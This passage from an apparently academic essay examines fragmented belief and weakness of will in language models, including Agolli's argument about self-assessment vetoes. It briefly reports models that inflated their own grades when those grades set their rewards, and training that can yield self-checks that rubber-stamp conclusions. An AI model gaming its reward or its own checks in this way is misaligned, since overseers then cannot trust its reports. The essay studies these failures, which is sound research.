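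Noise therefore does not explain the whole gap in this model, but the rest is not necessarily weakness of will. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the wrong option less often when they reasoned about the stakes before acting than when they first did an unrelated task of the same length. Someone weak-willed would keep choosing wrongly even while aware of their own judgement. These models did better after reasoning that could bring the judgement to mind, which fits fragmented belief more closely.

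The reasoning may bring up whatever rule is in the prompt rather than a moral judgement that the model already had. In other scenarios, where following a written rule would harm an absent third party, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and gpt-oss-20b towards following it.

### Whether one belief lies behind different answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers to different prompts reflect a single belief. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average. Each case had 16 separate prompts, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision, such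 as whether to take a bet.

Smolin and Wilder assigned each case a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes/no decision, the formula is

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

Here α and β are constants for each prompt, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

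Weaker models' decisions also depended on how the choice was framed. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event is more than 33% likely. An instruction to say yes above 33% should lead to the same decisions, but the weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept the bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

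These results count against the idea that capable models just produce a separate behaviour for each prompt. They are weaker evidence of belief, since the answers might agree only because they all respond to the same facts about a case. A simple formula that turned one clinical measurement into 16 outputs would also pass the test. None of the prompts asked a model to judge an answer it had given, so the coherence may not extend to a model's own errors.

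In a further experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case five times and gave several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that rejects its earlier claim in a new session may therefore have reached a different view the second time, without holding both views at once.

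### Information available for one purpose and not another

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) describe two people doing a crossword who need a six-letter word ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt". Both could use it in an essay and would say yes if asked whether it is an English word that ends in MT. But only one of them manages to fill in the blanks.

Elga and Rayo think it matters what the information is available for, as well as whether the other solver has it. They represent a state of mind as a table that lists kinds of situation and, for each, the probabilities the person relies on. On their account, an action is rational if it is best according to the probabilities listed for the person's situation, even when another row conflicts with them.

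Elga and Rayo's argument for dividing belief in this way starts from a chain of statements, each of which obviously implies the next. A competent thinker should never be less confident of a statement than of one that obviously implies it. A competent thinker with only one set of probabilities must therefore be at least as confident of the last statement as of the first, however hard it is to see the connection between the two. Such a thinker would have to accept every conclusion that obvious steps can reach, including the solutions to very hard logic problems. Ordinary people can't do this, and Elga and Rayo conclude that one way to describe them as logically competent is to give them several sets of probabilities.

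GPT-4's answers about the number 9677 fit this pattern. Dividing 9677 by each of the 25 primes below 100 leaves a remainder, which proves that it is prime. Each division is easy, yet GPT-4 could correctly reject 13 as a factor and still deny that the number was prime. A table for GPT-4 might have one row for questions about whether a number is prime and another for questions about a particular factor. Fragmentation would also explain why adding "Let's think step by step" or "Wait" improves answers, even though neither phrase contains any facts about the problem.

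This reading can explain too much. Elga and Rayo mention the worry that a table with very specific situations would become a mere list of habits. If the table had one row for every prompt, fragmented belief would be no different from having no single belief. The reading is informative only if each row covers many prompts, so that researchers can predict how a model will respond to new ones.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation, in which a thinker's beliefs are divided, from an alternative in which the thinker is limited in how it processes information. The alternative may better describe the snowballing errors, since the models had to answer in one step a question that takes many steps.

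A divided mind can also show weakness of will, or akrasia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Davidson later suggested that akrasia makes most sense when parts of a mind work partly independently. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, argues that a person can hold two best judgements at once and is akratic when acting on the less comprehensive one.

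### When it is better to go against one's own judgement

In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly disputed that akratic people should be made to obey their own judgement, which is the obvious remedy for an akratic model. One of the paper's examples, discussed in the blog post *acting rationally* (2019), is Emily, who has always thought that she should do a PhD in chemistry. Once she starts, she is restless and unhappy. The programme is wrong for her and her feelings are a response to that, but she thinks they are groundless. She quits while still judging that she ought to stay. Arpaly thinks Emily acts for good reasons, although she never used them in deliberating.

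In a passage from a later book, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly writes that following one's best judgement can sometimes be significantly irrational, while acting against it would be only trivially so. This claim is not meant as advice, because nobody can usefully decide to be akratic. The examples are also disputed. In *Rationality and morality*, Mason (2007) argues that Sam, the person in another example, does not act akratically.

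Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, replies that Arpaly overlooks a third option, which is to give up the judgement. If Emily's unhappiness gives her reason to distrust her plan, she can change her mind about the PhD and leave without any conflict. Whether this is allowed depends on how one states the requirement:

- **Narrow scope:** if you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
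- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

The narrow version requires Emily to stay. The wide version rules out only judging that she should stay without intending to, so she can satisfy it by either dropping the judgment or forming the intention.

### Agolli's case against automatic deference

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, considers the same question about the beliefs of AI agents that check their own work. In the main example, an agent examines a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but does not point to an error. The warning is wrong in this case, but the agent cannot tell. Agolli uses "self-assessment" for the part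 of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified. The self-assessment accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion, so it is epistemically akratic.

Agolli criticizes the rule that an agent should give up any belief it assesses as unjustified. A developer could implement this rule by automatically withdrawing every conclusion the agent rejects. The developer could also remove the conflict by rewarding the agent in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, but this could change either one.

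Most of the philosophers in this debate agree that something is wrong with an akratic agent, but that only yields a wide-scope requirement. They disagree about what should give way when a warning is misleading:

- On **defeat views**, the warning cancels the support that the source code gave to the conclusion, so the agent should drop its belief. Otherwise it could dismiss any criticism of its reasoning by appealing to the conclusion of that reasoning.
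- On the **right-reason view**, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. The source code does support the conclusion, so the agent should drop its negative judgement.
- On **level-splitting views**, the source code can still justify the belief while the warning justifies the judgement. The agent may then rationally keep both.

Only defeat views support the rule in this case, but the best argument for deferring to self-assessment does not depend on them. It comes from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who defends level-splitting. An agent that cannot tell good warnings from bad ones can either ignore them all or obey them all, and if most warnings are right, obeying them works better. Obeying only the accurate warnings would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people normally can't, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

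Agolli accepts that this argument succeeds for an agent with no way to discriminate. It assumes, however, that any sensitivity an agent has to its errors is available to its self-assessment. That could be false of an AI system. Agolli calls an agent dissociated if it meets two conditions:

1. When someone challenges a conclusion, the process that keeps or drops it uses an internal signal that carries information about whether the reasoning was sound.
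2. The self-assessment has no access to that signal, or to evidence of how well the agent's decisions to keep conclusions track sound reasoning.

Such an agent shows weakness of will because its mind is fragmented. It can use some information to decide what to keep but not to judge what is justified.

### A thousand warned conclusions

Suppose an evaluator has warned the agent about 1,000 conclusions, and 900 of the warnings are right. The other 100 conclusions come from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses one point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing.

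Dropping everything scores 0, and keeping everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. Suppose the internal signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. An agent that keeps only conclusions with the signal keeps 95 sound and 45 unsound ones and scores +50, so obeying every warning is no longer the best policy.

The self-assessment cannot use the signal, but Agolli gives it information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step.

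| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment correctly judges 920 of 1,000 conclusions, approving 40 sound ones and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But a veto changes the outcome only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of these 101 cases. Imposing the veto would leave the agent with 38 sound conclusions and one unsound one, lowering its score from 50 to 37.

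This happens because the veto changes the outcome only when the agent would otherwise keep its conclusion. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is usually present when the reasoning was sound. The veto therefore acts on the self-assessment's rejections that are most likely to be wrong.

The figure of 920 makes the self-assessment sound better than it is, since rejecting everything would be right 900 times. Decisions based on the signal alone are right 950 times. The example therefore shows only that a high overall score is not enough to justify a veto, which is still useful to anyone evaluating a model's self-checks. It does not show that the more accurate of two processes should give way to the less accurate one.

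The example also depends on a very strong signal. There are nine unsound conclusions for every sound one, so keeping only the conclusions with the signal beats dropping everything only if sound conclusions are more than nine times as likely as unsound ones to have it. In the example, they are 19 times as likely.

Real models have shown much weaker discrimination when challenged. In the FlipFlop experiment, GPT-4 kept 89.6% of its right answers and 69.7% of its wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.3. At those rates, an agent in Agolli's example would keep about 90 sound conclusions and 627 unsound ones, and score about −538. GPT-4 is an old model, and right answers are not the same as sound reasoning, but the comparison shows how much better a model would have to be.

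The self-assessment can be useful even when the agent should not discard every conclusion it rejects. Suppose that the agent reports the conclusions it keeps, with the same scoring, and can give up 0.2 points to check one first and withhold it if it is unsound. Of the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves, 38 are sound, so checking them would lose more points than it saved. Of the 101 that it rejects, 44 are unsound. Reporting these 101 unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them all would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. The agent therefore does best by keeping the rejected conclusions and checking them before it reports them.

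The agent could do equally well without being akratic. As Agolli points out, it could replace the judgement "this is unjustified" with a note to check the conclusion. The benefit comes from the extra information in the self-assessment, which the agent can use without holding conflicting attitudes.

### Why the conflict does not show what to change

Agolli compares the software agent with one that audits invoices. The auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, because two ledger entries have the same identifier. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, so the conclusion has no support. The agent correctly recognizes this in its self-assessment but keeps the conclusion. Both agents believe something that they judge to be unjustified, but the auditing agent should drop its belief, whereas the software agent needs a better-informed self-assessment.

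Two hypothetical groups each contain 1,000 warned conclusions, of which 100 are sound. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion and the agent keeps 140. Of those 140, 95 are sound in the first group and 45 in the second. A veto therefore lowers the first group's score from +50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0. The groups have the same number of conflicts and equally accurate warnings, so no rule based only on these two things can distinguish them.

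The same problem affects training that rewards agreement. A model can earn the reward by correcting its conclusions, but also by dropping sound ones or by learning to approve whatever it concludes. In the last case, which Agolli calls an echo, the self-assessment adds nothing to the conclusion. Agreement can also fall when a model improves. If the auditing agent had missed the faulty inference in its self-assessment and then learned to detect it, the self-assessment would start to conflict with the conclusion until the agent also learned to drop the conclusion.

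Agolli says that no study has trained a model specifically for agreement between belief and self-assessment, but cites related failures. In one, models whose own grades determined their rewards gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate. Consistency fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers that its own verdicts support, is closer to training for agreement. On plan arithmetic, the generator became less accurate after the first round while consistency kept rising. But the training improved accuracy on several other tasks, which is expected if agreement by itself does not determine which way a model changes.

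Under Agolli's alternative, Comparative Authority, a self-assessment that rejects a conclusion the agent keeps is a reason to look more closely, but not automatically a reason to withdraw the conclusion. Developers should give the self-assessment a veto only if they have evidence that the veto improves the agent's decisions about conclusions it would otherwise keep.

In practice, this means investigating the disputed reasoning instead of repeating the method that produced it. Developers should also let the self-assessment use any reliable signal the agent already uses, while keeping independent checks so that its result can still differ from the agent's. A negative verdict may be a stronger reason to change what the agent does than what it believes. An agent might reasonably keep its conclusion about the software library but mark it as disputed, or delay an irreversible step until someone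 has checked it.

That evidence is hard to get. To measure how often a self-assessment is right when it disagrees with the agent, developers need cases where they already know whether the reasoning was sound. If they have no such cases and most warnings are right, Lasonen-Aarnio's argument for deferring still applies.

### What would justify calling these states beliefs

Two conflicting outputs are not enough for akrasia, because an output need not express a belief. Agolli looks instead at how each state affects the agent's later activity. An agent that believes a conclusion uses it unconditionally as a premise and acts on it, whereas an agent that holds it as a working hypothesis would draw consequences from it only provisionally, to decide what to check next. The negative judgement should also affect how the agent qualifies its report, whether it asks for verification, and how it answers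 if asked whether the conclusion is established.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate where the model can be expected to have true beliefs (accuracy), cohere with the model's other beliefs (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). Most of the error probes meet the accuracy requirement at best. They seldom transferred well between tasks, which counts against uniformity, and few experiments showed that the model used what the probe had found.

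Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence that models use the answers they represent internally. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions accompanied by a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York according to the BBC. While the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a neutral prompt and recorded whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. The model's final answer tended to be the one that appeared more often. Strengthening one of the two answers inside the model steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

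This shows that the representations affect the answer, but it doesn't show that they are beliefs. A model can represent New York because it is considering or rejecting the claim. Averaging over the whole reasoning trace reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Agolli proposes a test for whether an agent has two attitudes with separate grounds or one attitude that it expresses inconsistently. The test borrows the idea of a double dissociation from neuropsychology, where researchers use it to show that two abilities depend on different mechanisms. It has two parts:

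1. Keep the warning and the evaluator's record the same, and change the internal signal. The agent's decision to keep its conclusion should change, but its self-assessment should not.
2. Keep the signal the same, and change the evaluator's record. The self-assessment should change, but where the signal is strong, the agent should still keep its conclusion.

A model with a single underlying attitude should fail the test, because changing that attitude would affect both outputs. But passing would not establish belief. A word processor that autocorrects spelling by one rule and underlines doubtful words by another would pass an equivalent test, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. The test therefore supports a claim of akrasia only if the two states also function as a belief and a judgement. Agolli's argument about vetoes and agreement does not depend on this, since it also applies to two processes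 that have no beliefs.

### Whether any current model fits

Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that a current system is dissociated. Existing experiments measure whether a model's answers are correct, but the argument needs a signal of whether its reasoning was sound. These can differ because a model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, or a false one by good reasoning from misleading information. No study has shown either that a model uses such a signal after a credible warning but cannot access it when assessing itself.

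Agolli cites some evidence for each half of the description. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B readily changed its answers after contrary advice when its confidence was below a certain level, and resisted when its confidence was above it. That suggests an internal signal affects which answers a model keeps. Jack Lindsey (2025) tested models' access to their own states by inserting representations of known concepts into them and asking them about those states. Even under the best conditions, the most capable models succeeded only about 20% of the time.

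Other results suggest that self-assessment can use the relevant signals. In the later study of Gemma 3 27B, the activations that predicted which wrong answers the model would reject also causally affected its verdicts. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that models could often learn from examples to report which of two competing answers was dominant inside them, with accuracy well above chance. A signal that affects a model's verdicts does not meet the second condition for dissociation, although the model might have other signals that do.

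The closest example of weakness of will so far is the engineering reply in which Claude Opus 5 stated that a load was beyond the point of collapse and then used that load to calculate a bending moment. The model reasoned from a premise it had rejected in the same reply. But it may have done the calculation only because the question asked for it, without believing that the beam could bear the load. To tell the difference, someone would have to ask the model to act on the result, for instance by deciding whether the beam is safe to build.
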